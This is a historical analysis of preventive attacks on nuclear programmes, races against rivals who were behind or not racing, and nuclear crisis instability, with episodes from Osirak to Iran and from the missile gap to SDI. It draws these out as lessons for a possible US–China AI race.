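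China tested its bomb on 16 October, and the Americans then discovered that they had misunderstood the programme. The bomb used enriched uranium, which the plant at Lanzhou had been producing since January. Analysts had assumed for years that China would use plutonium. They had mistaken part of the Baotou complex for a plutonium reactor and thought the Lanzhou plant was behind schedule. As late as August they had predicted that the test would not come before 1965. The commandos could have destroyed the supposed reactor at Baotou and left the enrichment plant running.

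### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Iraq would otherwise have made several nuclear bombs and destroyed Israel. Iraq had fought Israel in the wars of 1948 and 1973. Israel had already tried less drastic methods. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) reports that Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant in 1979, damaging the reactor cores meant for Iraq, and may have murdered engineers working for the Iraqi programme.

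Israel's bombing of the Iraqi reactor looked more successful than most preventive attacks. It took less than two minutes, Israel lost nobody, and Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it fought the United States ten years later. Reiter argues that the strike had little to do with Iraq's lack of a weapon, because the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs 5 kilograms. The Israelis estimated that the reactor could make about 8 kilograms a year, the French 4, the Iraqis 2 and the CIA about 1. To divert enough for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move heavy radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times in front of French technicians, and France could have stopped supplying fuel.

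Saddam Hussein responded to the attack by releasing his leading nuclear physicist from prison and ordering a secret weapons programme. Reiter reports that the number of scientists grew from 400 to 7,000 and spending from $400 million to $10 billion. Iraq remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the destruction of Osirak while the secret work went on elsewhere.

The researcher Jeremy Tamsett, whose case for the strike Reiter disputes, argues that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was slower and harder. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack did push Iraq onto the harder route, but also triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

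The strike therefore at most delayed Iraq's nuclear program, and it probably made Iraq more determined. Iraq's chief scientist expected to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994, but the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped him. Israel could not have planned on either when it bombed the reactor.

### Iran

*Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* (Messmer, December 2024) presented Osirak as a warning about miscalculation. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attack.

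Israeli leaders had long described an Iranian bomb as a threat to their country's existence. Iran had accumulated more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% that weapons generally need. But the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

For years the difficulty and danger had discouraged an attack on Iran. It had several important nuclear sites where Iraq had one, and it could retaliate through allied militias or close the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. By 2025 retaliation seemed less of a threat because Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally. Israel had also damaged Iran's air defences the year before.

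The war lasted twelve days, and President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, and Trump said one reason was to prevent an Iranian bomb. That war was still going on in November. It had killed at least 8,000 people and driven up oil prices, according to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*.

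Outsiders now know less about the programme than they did before the first attack. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day Israel struck, but Iran cancelled the visit. In a confidential report of November 2026, the agency said it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. It also cannot rule out that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Metro Vaartha's *ഇറാൻ ആണവപദ്ധതിയിൽ ആശങ്കയുമായി യുഎൻ* reports that Iran told the agency it could not discuss renewed inspections while Trump was threatening further strikes.

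Experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) agree that the attacks badly damaged Iran's main nuclear sites, but warn that Iran may still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs if it is processed further. In October Vice President Vance was demanding a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity as a condition for ending the war, according to Murphy's *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026).

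It is too early to judge the attacks by whether Iran ever gets a bomb. The bombing has set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, and the country had no known nuclear weapon in November 2026. But after eight months the attackers had to decide again whether to attack, with worse information than before.

### When states attack

Four episodes can't show what makes an attack likely, because they leave out the many nuclear programmes that nobody considered attacking. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compiled every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tested statistically what distinguished these cases. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking a country if they had fought it before, if its government was highly autocratic, and if the two had divergent foreign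 policy interests. The prospects of military retaliation and international condemnation did not appear to deter them.

The coefficient for past violent conflict was 2.845, nearly three times its standard error of 1.006. Other researchers later obtained the same figures from Fuhrmann and Kreps' data and code, which confirms the calculation but not the judgement about which cases count as serious. Some serious cases may also still be secret. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, claimed in 1988 that the discussions about China had been only talk, but declassified documents later showed that officials had drawn up plans.

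The finding about retaliation rests on data that include plans governments abandoned, so fear of retaliation could still stop a state from carrying out an attack it was willing to consider. Several cases in Fuhrmann's survey seem to fit this pattern. The United States held back from bombing China, and North Korea in 1994, partly because of the likely military consequences. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, and Indian officials feared international condemnation.

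Uncertainty about whether a rival is building a weapon can lead a state to attack even when the rival is not building one. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models a state deciding whether to invest in a weapon that would greatly increase its power. If its rival can see the decision perfectly, the state does not invest, because it knows that investing would provoke an attack, and peace prevails. If the state can invest secretly, it may try to finish the weapon before its rival can respond. The rival anticipates this and may strike without conclusive evidence.

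Suppose a state would lose 5 units if its rival's secret programme succeeded, and 1 unit by launching a strike that would always stop the programme. The state gains by striking if it thinks the chance that the programme exists is above 20%. If strikes worked only half the time, that chance would have to be above 40%. More effective strikes therefore make mistaken attacks more likely. Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an illustration, since Iraq no longer had a nuclear weapons programme.

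### Are soldiers keener than civilians?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Perils of Proliferation* (1994) that military officers are more inclined than civilian leaders to favour preventive war. In his view, officers tend to think war is inevitable in the long run, which makes an early war look better than a late one. They also prefer offensive plans and have less responsibility for the political aftermath. If he is right, countries where soldiers control policy are more dangerous during a shift in power.

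The early Cold War fits his claim fairly well. Anderson and the 1954 study group, who favored preventive war, were military, and civilian leaders overruled them. But Ridgway, a general, opposed it, and Matthews, Russell and von Neumann, who supported it, were civilians.

The roles were nearly reversed over China. Kennedy and Bundy pressed for action, and the Joint Chiefs warned against it. Less than three weeks after the test, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, also a civilian, was still telling the Chiefs that China's nuclear sites would be worth attacking if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam. The Chiefs were willing to consider force and also suggested studying a nuclear strike. But having to work out how many aircraft an attack would need and what China might do next made them more cautious than the politicians.

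In Israel in 1981, Prime Minister Begin pushed for the strike. His military chief of staff supported him, but the head of military intelligence advised against it. In India the prime minister took the lead. William Perry, the civilian US defence secretary during the 1994 North Korean crisis, later wrote that he had been prepared to risk war to stop the North's nuclear programme.

This evidence probably over-represents civilians who favoured attacking, because an officer's proposal that no politician took up would rarely be recorded as a serious plan. It still counts against relying on civilian control to prevent an attack. A civilian planner did more than any other official to weaken the case for bombing China, by asking what China would do with a nuclear weapon.

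### What carries over to AI

Attackers have had most success against programmes that depended on a single facility. Israel needed to destroy only one reactor in Iraq, Osirak, and only one in Syria in 2007. Like those reactors, a large AI training site is expensive, conspicuous and easiest to attack before it is finished. Its commercial purpose might not protect it, since Israel attacked Osirak even though it was formally a civilian reactor under international safeguards.

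However, anything that survives an attack would be harder to control. Inspectors have lost track of several hundred kilograms of Iranian uranium, and a trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy to another building before an attack. The scientists would probably survive too, as they did in Iraq.

Progress in AI is also less visible than progress toward a nuclear weapon. A nuclear programme needs particular materials and usually ends in a test that seismometers can detect, yet American intelligence still misjudged China's programme. AI development involves no such test, and no rival government would get the access that METR had inside Anthropic. In Debs and Monteiro's model, this kind of uncertainty leads states to strike on suspicion.

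Better monitoring might not bring the peace their model predicts, either, because it does so only if the watched state can choose not to invest. Companies build AI for profit, so a government that wanted to reassure its rival would have to restrain one of its largest industries.

None of the weapons in these episodes proved decisive. The United States could not impose its will on the Soviet Union even when it had a monopoly on the atomic bomb. If leaders came to believe that superintelligence would give its owner that power, they would have a stronger reason to attack than Kennedy had, and a study like Robert Johnson's might not reassure them.

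The biggest difference is that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union after it had the bomb, and the Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear sites during a border conflict in 1969, but neither country attacked. Fuhrmann's survey includes only one attack on a nuclear-armed state's facilities, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 war and missed.

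The United States and Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, have carried out the main peacetime strikes on nuclear programs, against states that had no nuclear weapons. This fits Burdette and Demelash's expectation that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to break one. Weaker states have also considered attacking. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, and Libya looked unsuccessfully for partners to attack it in 1981. But a state with the first AGI would be threatening a rival that could already destroy its cities. Israel did not face that danger from Iraq or Syria.

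Covert sabotage avoids some of the danger of escalation, because the victim may not be sure who did it and can choose not to retaliate. In 1979, explosions in France damaged reactor cores bound for Iraq but did not start a war. A similar operation against an AI programme might target chips or power equipment on their way to a data centre.

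## Why have governments raced against rivals who were behind or not racing?

A government that fears a rival's breakthrough can try to make the breakthrough first instead of attacking. During the Second World War the Allies did both. They sent commandos and bombers against a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, an ingredient for one kind of nuclear reactor, and the United States spent two billion dollars to build an atomic bomb before Germany could. Before most of that money was spent, Germany had decided against an industrial-scale effort to build a bomb. In 1960 American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have well over a hundred intercontinental missiles ready by the middle of 1961, when it actually had four.

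### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely drafted. They warned that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs, and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. In October the US government began a small research programme, which Digital History describes as the origin of the Manhattan Project.

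American scientists' fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the American bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He expected American bombs to take a year longer. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme, so he was inferring its progress from American progress. In the same memo, he asked for more effort to gather intelligence. His fear seems to have been genuine, but it also helped him argue for more work on his project.

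Compton was right that German physicists knew roughly what the Americans knew, but the Germans thought a bomb would take an immense effort that their country could hardly spare, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, they had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project would probably fail, and they continued research on a much smaller scale. The United States moved from research to production that same year, so Germany gave up on a bomb as the American effort grew.

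British intelligence officers were the first to realise, by the end of 1943, that the German programme was not on course to produce a bomb. They had a spy in Germany, the chemist Paul Rosbaud, and could easily track the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the physicist most likely to lead a bomb project. They saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon. But he refused to treat this as settled while there was a definite possibility that it was wrong. Germany reportedly had enough uranium, and its scientists had shown an early interest. Groves wanted both facts explained before he would disregard the danger. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few members of Congress in February that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. When he briefed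 some of them again in June, he spoke of the race with Germany in the past tense.

Better evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies into Europe to investigate German research. In November 1944 they reached Strasbourg, where the German scientists they captured would not talk but had left many papers, HistoryNet reports. From these papers and other evidence, Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time. Years later he called the Strasbourg documents "irrefutable", in a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, but at the time he was less sure and wanted further confirmation. Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the Allies had captured the remaining German scientists and materials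 in the spring of 1945.

The project did not slow down after the mission reached Strasbourg, when the first American test was still eight months away. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, was almost the only person to leave. He had joined to stop Hitler from being the only one with a bomb, and he asked to leave once it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their own project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

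Four decades later, Rotblat tried in *Rotblat Account* to explain why his colleagues had stayed. The reason they gave most often was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought even these were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his departure could not start an argument among those who remained.

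His account relies on private conversations and an old memory, but none of the motives he lists depended on Germany building a bomb. Rotblat also recalled Groves, who led the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. The war with Japan gave the government a serious reason, beyond inertia, to continue. But Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, had told Roosevelt in 1943 that using the bomb against Japan would change the project's emphasis. The project had begun as a way to deter a nuclear-armed enemy, but it became a way to attack a country without nuclear weapons.

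### The missile gap

The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. By the end of the year, American intelligence agencies were predicting that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it ran a crash programme.

The number 500 came from an earlier scare about bombers, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the missile gap. In July 1955 American air attachés in Moscow counted 28 long-range Bison bombers at an air display. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed and that production would accelerate, and the 1956 national estimate warned of 500 bombers within four or five years. The analysts also thought Moscow would need roughly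 that many to attack the United States.

Economists at the CIA disproved the forecast of 500 Soviet bombers by studying the numbers on the planes' tails. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently making planes in batches of five, but the forecast required batches of ten. After Sputnik the agencies abandoned the forecast, but in Kaplan's account the Air Force changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500.

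*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written inside the CIA, records most of the estimates that followed. The table below shows how many Soviet ICBM launchers each agency expected, or thought it had found, in mid-1961. The August 1960 figures are from Bird and Bird. The September 1961 figures, except the Air Force's, describe the force in that month.

| Date of estimate | CIA or joint estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
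|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | low end of joint range |
| August 1960 | between 50 and 200 | about 200 | about 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 10–25 |
| Actual number, from later analysis | 4 | 4 | 4 |

American satellites photographed Soviet ICBM sites in the summer of 1961, and analysts relied on the photographs for their September estimate. They had good coverage of only a little over half the likely areas, and allowed for some sites they had missed. When they reviewed the whole Soviet programme later in the 1960s, they concluded that the Soviets had had four launchers at the time of the estimate. In September 1961 they also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. In February 1960 they had forecast 350 to 450 for the same date, and the Air Force had forecast 640.

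Other agencies also overestimated the Soviet missile force. The Air Force's figure for mid-1961 fell within the agencies' joint range of February 1960, which was 35 to 50 times too high. Almost everyone assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile it was testing. That missile was powerful and reliable, but its fuel could not stay in it for long, and it needed enormous support facilities. Around 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller model, according to the estimate published in the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The same analysts had been about right on shorter-range missiles, for which the Soviet Union had some 250 to 300 launchers, mostly within range of Europe.

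### Looking for missiles that were not there

To disprove the missile gap, analysts had to show that Soviet launch sites did not exist in a vast country that foreigners could barely visit. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the known test range. CIA analysts estimated from American experience that a large missile programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and they found no trace of them. The Air Force replied that the United States was failing to collect the evidence.

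This was a fair answer at first. Suppose an analyst thinks a large Soviet force and a tiny one are equally likely. If a search that would detect a large force only one time in ten finds nothing, he should lower his estimate of the chance of a large force from 50% to about 47%. If the search would detect it nine times in ten, he should lower his estimate to about 9%. Until satellites worked, American searches were closer to the one-in-ten case. President Eisenhower had suspended U-2 spy plane flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months to avoid provoking Moscow. The flights ended for good on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down Gary Powers on his way to photograph two suspected ICBM sites. That August, the first fully successful satellite took more usable pictures of the country than all 24 U-2 flights combined.

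No search could change some officers' view that the Soviet Union had hidden missiles. Generals James Walsh and George Keegan led intelligence at the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers. They gave briefings on Soviet missiles that they said were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. A photograph of an empty field was no evidence against this claim, because the missiles were supposed to be inside buildings.

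Soviet leaders deliberately made the error worse. Nikita Khrushchev announced in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts at first believed him. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the Americans and British, told them in 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing and had practically no ICBMs. The bluff may have hurt the Soviet Union more than it helped. The United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once after the 1957 launches, and Khrushchev's boasts made it harder to argue for fewer.

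### Who gained from the higher figures

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence warrants. The people who do it may be sincere, but it spreads more easily when they also benefit from it.

The Air Force had the most to gain, because a large Soviet missile force was its main argument for building thousands of missiles and for getting a larger share of the defence budget than the Army and Navy. Missile manufacturers gained as well. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an assistant to the president of Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington was a Democrat who hoped to become president and had often attacked Eisenhower over defence. He took Lanphier to Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, who had the claim investigated. The investigators found no evidence for it and suspected that Lanphier's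 sources were counting tests of shorter-range missiles.

Lanphier noticed that the CIA's count of Soviet missile tests didn't fit the forecast that Moscow would soon deploy hundreds of ICBMs. Convair's engineers thought a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for use, and the CIA had counted only six. He concluded that the CIA must have missed many tests, but its count was correct and the forecast was wrong.

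The Army and Navy, which gave low estimates, had interests too. If the Soviet Union had few missiles, the Air Force would need less money, leaving more for them. Other officials discounted their figures for this reason, and also distrusted naval intelligence because its head had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, but this doesn't show that they had analysed the evidence better, because they may have been biased in the direction that happened to be right.

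Secrecy made the high figures hard to correct. Eisenhower had an aide find out why the Soviet bombers forecast earlier had never appeared, and learned how many assumptions that forecast had depended on. He therefore doubted the new missile forecast, but he could not explain his doubts to Congress without revealing the U-2 and a radar station in Turkey used to monitor Soviet tests. Analysts at RAND, who then worked mainly for the Air Force, lost access to the joint estimates after 1958 and saw only the Air Force's. When they wanted to be cautious, they assumed a Soviet attack with 150 or 250 missiles, unaware that some agencies were predicting only 50.

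Lowering the estimate also looked suspicious. In 1959 the Secretary of Defense had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor said there would be no gap, explaining that analysts were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the Senate hearing a week later, demanded to know why the basis for the estimate had changed. Dulles insisted that the new figures also reflected better evidence, but the senators were unconvinced. Several of the Democrats who pressed the issue, including Johnson and John Kennedy, were seeking the presidency that year.

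### Why Moscow waited until Hiroshima

Soviet leaders knew far more about the Manhattan Project than Americans knew about German physics or Soviet missiles. In September 1941 a spy in London reported that Britain had decided to build an atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos, later sent Moscow a sketch of the American bomb with its main dimensions. He also reported that the Americans planned to test it in July 1945 and, if it worked, use it against Japan.

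Holloway (2004) recounts in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* that Stalin authorised new research in September 1942 to see whether a bomb was feasible, and the work grew during the war. But he made it a high-priority industrial project only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later he set up a special committee under Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the secret police, to run the project. Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, to ask for whatever he liked.

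*Stalin & the Bomb* (Carnegie Quarterly, 1995), an account of Holloway's research, reports that a Soviet intelligence officer blamed the delay on Beria, who had suspected that the reports were disinformation meant to lure the country into huge spending on work with no future. A reviewer of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* objects that Beria himself began the atomic espionage and first alerted Stalin to the Western projects in early 1942. Both may be true, since Beria could have ordered the espionage and then distrusted what his spies told him.

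The war is another possible explanation. The German invasion stopped Soviet nuclear research in June 1941, and a country fighting for survival had little to spare for a weapon that might arrive too late. The war explains the small programme of 1942 better than it explains the lack of urgency in the summer of 1945. Germany had surrendered by then and the American test was imminent, yet neither Stalin nor Beria seems to have grasped how much the bomb would matter. When President Truman mentioned a new weapon at Potsdam in July, Stalin calmly replied that he hoped the Americans would make "good use of it against the Japanese", according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office.

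The Soviets then rushed to build a bomb. Hundreds of thousands of people worked on the project, many of them prisoners, and the haste damaged the environment and the workers' health. The spies' work was valuable once the leaders believed it. The best estimates suggest that without espionage, the Soviet Union would not have built the bomb it tested in 1949 until 1951 or 1952.

Fuchs also reported how few bombs the United States had: 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948. These were too few to threaten the Soviet Union seriously, and knowing this gave Stalin time to build his own. Even so, he expected Washington to use its bombs as a threat, and he took a hard line over Berlin and eastern Europe to show that he would not be intimidated. Holloway thinks this hastened the breakdown of the wartime alliance.

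### Was it reasonable to race?

The case for the Manhattan Project is strong given what Americans knew at the time. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission and started work on uranium early, and the Germans quickly rebuilt the Norwegian heavy-water plant after the Allies damaged it, as HistoryNet points out. Germany failed to build a bomb because of a decision that no American knew about.

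The stakes also justified acting on a small chance of a German bomb, by the same reasoning that can justify a strike on a suspected weapons programme. If being at the mercy of a nuclear-armed Hitler was a hundred times as bad as paying for the Manhattan Project, and the project would reliably prevent it, the project was worthwhile as long as the chance of it happening was above 1%. Compton feared a chance well above that. Groves's remaining doubts in early 1944 were also enough to justify the project, because no spy could have proved that the chance was below 1%. When the feared loss is large enough, a government can justify racing on almost any evidence, including evidence that its rival has stopped.

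This calculation leaves out what racing does to other countries. If racing also provokes an arms race with a third country that costs twenty times as much as the original project, the threshold rises from 1% to 21%. By early 1944 the chance of a German bomb was probably well below that. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if the Americans had confided in him, because he feared their monopoly. But Stalin made building a bomb a priority only after the Americans had one.

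The missile estimates are harder to defend, but Bird and Bird call them "reasonable, although erroneous". The Soviets had tested an ICBM first, they concealed what they were building, and Penkovsky himself warned that they would eventually have many missiles. Underestimating them might have left the United States exposed. The RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter gave the most careful version of this worry. He cared less about the number of missiles on each side than about whether American bombers could survive a surprise attack and retaliate. The CIA's August 1960 estimate implied that Soviet missiles could threaten most American bomber bases by late 1961, but the Army and Navy's estimate implied that the bombers would be fairly safe until about 1963, when the United States would have missiles in submarines and hardened silos.

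Wohlstetter's argument supports protecting the bombers whichever estimate was right, but it doesn't require having more missiles than the enemy. The Air Force dispersed its bombers and kept some in the air, which also strengthened its case for buying more bombers, but it successfully resisted putting them in hardened underground shelters. Officers objected that the shelters might cost ten billion dollars or more and might not protect against radiation. Kaplan thought the real reason was that shelters would have made the dispersal and airborne patrols less necessary.

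To know whether it is really in a race, a government has to find out what its rival has decided to do, which is also the disputed point in the story of a US–China AI race. In both 1942 and 1960, Americans misjudged this by relying on their own country's experience. Compton assumed that Germany would make the same choice as the United States, and the missile analysts assumed that Moscow would deploy whatever it tested. American experience was much more useful for judging what a rival programme would require. By 1944 the Manhattan Project had become so large that Germany could hardly have built an equivalent under Allied bombing without anyone noticing. Similarly, the CIA's estimate of 500,000 missing construction workers gave sound reason to doubt the supposed Soviet missile deployment more than a year before satellites settled the matter.

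## Can a weapon that does not yet exist make a nuclear crisis more dangerous?

A weapon that does not yet exist can make a nuclear crisis more dangerous if a government believes the weapon will take away its ability to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence depends on that ability. If a country can still destroy its attacker's cities after a surprise attack, nobody gains by attacking it. Strategists call this ability a secure second strike, and Wohlstetter feared in the late 1950s that American bombers could not provide one. Losing it creates crisis instability, because an attacker can then gain by striking first.

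### How a crisis becomes unstable

Suppose a country would lose 100 if its enemy struck first, 90 if it struck first and suffered retaliation, and nothing if neither side attacked. It should strike only if it thinks the chance of an imminent enemy attack is above 90%. Now suppose new technology lets whoever strikes first destroy most of the other side's missiles, so that the country would lose only 30 by striking first. The threshold falls to 30%. Both sides can work this out, so each knows the other would now attack on much weaker suspicion, and therefore has more reason to suspect an attack. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

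Even a missile defence too weak to stop a full attack can make striking first more attractive. Suppose a country can shoot down 100 warheads and its enemy has 1,000. If the enemy fires them all, 900 get through. But if the country attacks first and destroys 900 on the ground, it can shoot down the remaining 100.

A government that fears for its ability to retaliate can spread out its forces by sending submarines to sea and moving missiles and bombers to new sites. This makes them harder to hit, but it looks like preparation for war. The government can also let local commanders launch if they lose contact with the capital. An attack on the leadership would then not prevent retaliation, but more people could start a war by mistake. The Soviet Union partly automated the decision to launch with a system known as the "dead hand".

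A government can also plan to launch on warning, firing its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Suppose the sensors detect 99% of real attacks and give a false alarm on 1% of days. In calm times, a leader might put the chance of an attack on a given day at one in 100,000, and an alarm would raise it to only about 0.1%. In a crisis, the same leader might put the chance at 1%, and the same alarm would raise it to 50%. A government that launches when it considers an attack at least 30% likely would then fire, while one that requires 90% would wait. The last option is to strike first without waiting for an alarm.

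A weapon that does not exist cannot destroy any missiles tonight. It can still affect tonight's crisis if a government has already put its forces on a shorter fuse in anticipation, wrongly believes that its rival has the weapon, or reads ambiguous moves as part of a plan to disarm it. (A government may also attack preventively, years ahead, but that needs no crisis.)

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

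On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme into defences that could destroy ballistic missiles before they reached American soil. Recent experiments with beam weapons had encouraged him, according to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars.

Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate after an American first strike. American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defences. They thought Moscow would have little confidence in stopping a full American attack, but would value its defences against the weakened retaliation that might follow a Soviet attack. Moscow also saw that the United States was building more accurate missiles and was about to station some in Europe, within a few minutes' flight of Soviet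 territory, and together these steps looked like a plan for a first strike.

Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the Soviet defence industry, to show that officials at first did very little in private. The commission overseeing military industry held about 20 meetings in the third quarter of 1983, and none dealt with anything that could be linked to Reagan's missile defence initiative. An expert group under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that the Americans were unlikely to deploy even prototypes of beam weapons before about 2000.

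The defence industry was more enthusiastic, because SDI helped it argue for its own projects. In July 1985 the Soviet government approved two large research programmes, one for ground-based defences and one for space weapons. They were meant to produce the technology for a multi-layered Soviet defence by 1995, in case one was needed. Most of the projects were old ones regrouped under the new programmes. Podvig therefore doubts the claim, often made by people who credit SDI with winning the Cold War, that the response put measurable extra strain on the Soviet economy.

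In October 1986 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik. Gorbachev offered deep cuts in offensive weapons but withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit missile defence. They lost the agreement over a system whose most ambitious parts were, by Soviet experts' estimate, about fourteen years from a prototype. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports that Gerold Yonas, first chief scientist of the US missile defence programme, SDI, studied the summit through memoirs, Soviet documents and interviews, and found a history of deception, missed opportunities and misunderstandings. He has nevertheless always felt that SDI played some part in ending the Cold War.

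Two days after the summit, the Soviet leadership asked for ways to defeat an American defence instead of copying it. The resulting plans, approved in 1987, relied mostly on proven and fairly cheap technology. Engineers proposed missiles that would burn their fuel faster to spend less time exposed, spin to spread a laser's heat, and release decoys. One design gave the largest Soviet missile eight second stages, so a single target would become eight early in its flight. Other projects were designed to attack the American satellites directly.

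These plans made the Soviet leadership confident enough to drop its demand for limits on SDI in 1987, and it signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles that year. It never carried out the missile countermeasures, which were a fallback in case arms control failed and would have had to wait for the next generation of missiles in the mid-1990s. But the research continued. Soviet engineers flight-tested a gliding warhead designed to evade defences twice in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004 in response to newer American plans.

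Podvig concludes that SDI hindered disarmament and strengthened the people in Moscow who wanted confrontation. Nothing in his account suggests that it led the Soviet Union to loosen control over its nuclear weapons or consider striking first, although Kataev's papers are a better record of programmes and meetings than of private fears. The danger would have come later, in the new arms race that Podvig thinks would have followed without arms control and made the nuclear balance less stable, whether or not SDI worked. Soviet designers at one point discussed deploying as many as a hundred anti-satellite interceptors. These would have been most useful just before a missile launch, giving Moscow a reason to act early in a crisis.

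### How close did 1983 come to war?

The most serious Soviet fears of the period had other causes. In 1981, almost two years before Reagan's speech, the KGB began Operation RYAN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"), in which its officers abroad were to look for signs that NATO was preparing a surprise strike. The KGB also created a unit to run a computer model that compared the two sides' strength. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model was meant to warn when the Soviet Union had become so relatively weak that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. Moscow was in effect trying to calculate when its rival would gain a decisive advantage.

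Tension was very high by the autumn of 1983. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and in October the United States invaded Grenada. The first of the new American missiles were due in Europe in November. The commander of Soviet missile defences later compared them to a cocked pistol at Moscow's temple.

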